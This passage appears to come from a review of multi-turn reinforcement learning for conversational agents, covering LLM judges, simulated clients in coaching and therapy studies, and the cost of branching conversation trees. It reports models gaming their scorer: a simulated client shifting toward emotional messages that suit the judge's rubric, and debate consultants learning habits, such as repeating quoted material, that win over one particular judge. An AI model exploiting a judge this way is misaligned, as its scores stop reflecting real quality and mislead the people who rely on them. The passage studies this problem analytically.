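The client also seems to have adapted to the judge's rubric, which gives low scores to a coach who pushes for change while the client is upset. Before co-training, the judge classed 13.5% of the client's messages to the original coach as mainly emotional. By the eighth round, the figure was 82.5%. These emotional messages may be good practice for handling distress, but they may also have taught the coach to deal with one unusual kind of client, whose behaviour works well under that rubric.

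A trained motivational interviewing practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs of coach replies. These were the pairs with the largest score gaps in four rounds, so agreement on typical pairs could be lower. Agreement fell from 18 of 20 in the third round to 13 of 20 in the ninth, then rose to 15 of 20 in the twelfth. Long and colleagues suggest that both replies in a pair had become competent by the later rounds, so the differences between them were subtler.

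A model can also learn what persuades one particular scorer. Arnesen and colleagues trained both debaters and *consultants*, which argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. Both kinds of model became more convincing to the judge they trained against. The researchers then tried a different judge, an ordinary GPT-4o. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. Averaging over more branches wouldn't correct such a habit, because the same judge would reward it at every ending.

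Baruch and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as both patient and scorer in training and testing, so their results can't show whether the improvement would carry over to other judges. One item on their working-alliance questionnaire is whether the therapist shared its feelings, which a real patient may not want from a chatbot. They report a moderate correlation between the scorer's ratings and human assessments.

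The choice of model to write the continuations also matters, because a reply's value changes as later behaviour improves. Li and colleagues compared fresh continuations from the latest model with continuations from the model before training, adjusted statistically for the difference between the two. Fresh continuations gave more correct answers on three sets of search questions (30 against 24 out of 103, 15 against 8 out of 100, and 19 against 12 out of 200) but fewer on the largest set (254 against 261 out of 2,096). An advantage for fresh continuations is plausible for long searches, but each difference is only six or seven questions.

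### The cost of branching

A full tree quickly becomes too large. The table shows how many assistant replies one opening prompt needs with four alternatives at each turn. The middle column follows Baruch and colleagues' design, which adds two further assistant replies after each alternative and keeps only the winner. The last column follows RTPO, which has one trunk and runs each of the four siblings at every turn to the end of the conversation.

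| Assistant turns | Full tree | Short look-ahead | Trunk with siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 84 | 36 | 27 |
| 5 | 1,364 | 60 | 65 |
| 10 | 1,398,100 | 120 | 230 |

Savage cites this growth as the reason for stopping at two turns. The ways of reducing computation have different drawbacks. A short look-ahead misses consequences that appear later in the conversation, and siblings along one trunk provide no information about prefixes outside it. RTPO may also take longer than expected from its number of replies, because its stages run in sequence and each turn has to wait for training on the turn after it.

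Branching on the user's side multiplies the number of conversations again. Long and colleagues use three coach replies and three client answers to each, which gives 9 endings after one exchange and 81 after two. Five exchanges would give 59,049. Their two-exchange tree contains 90 client messages. If real clients wrote them, each person would have to answer several versions of the same session or continue conversations that someone else had started.
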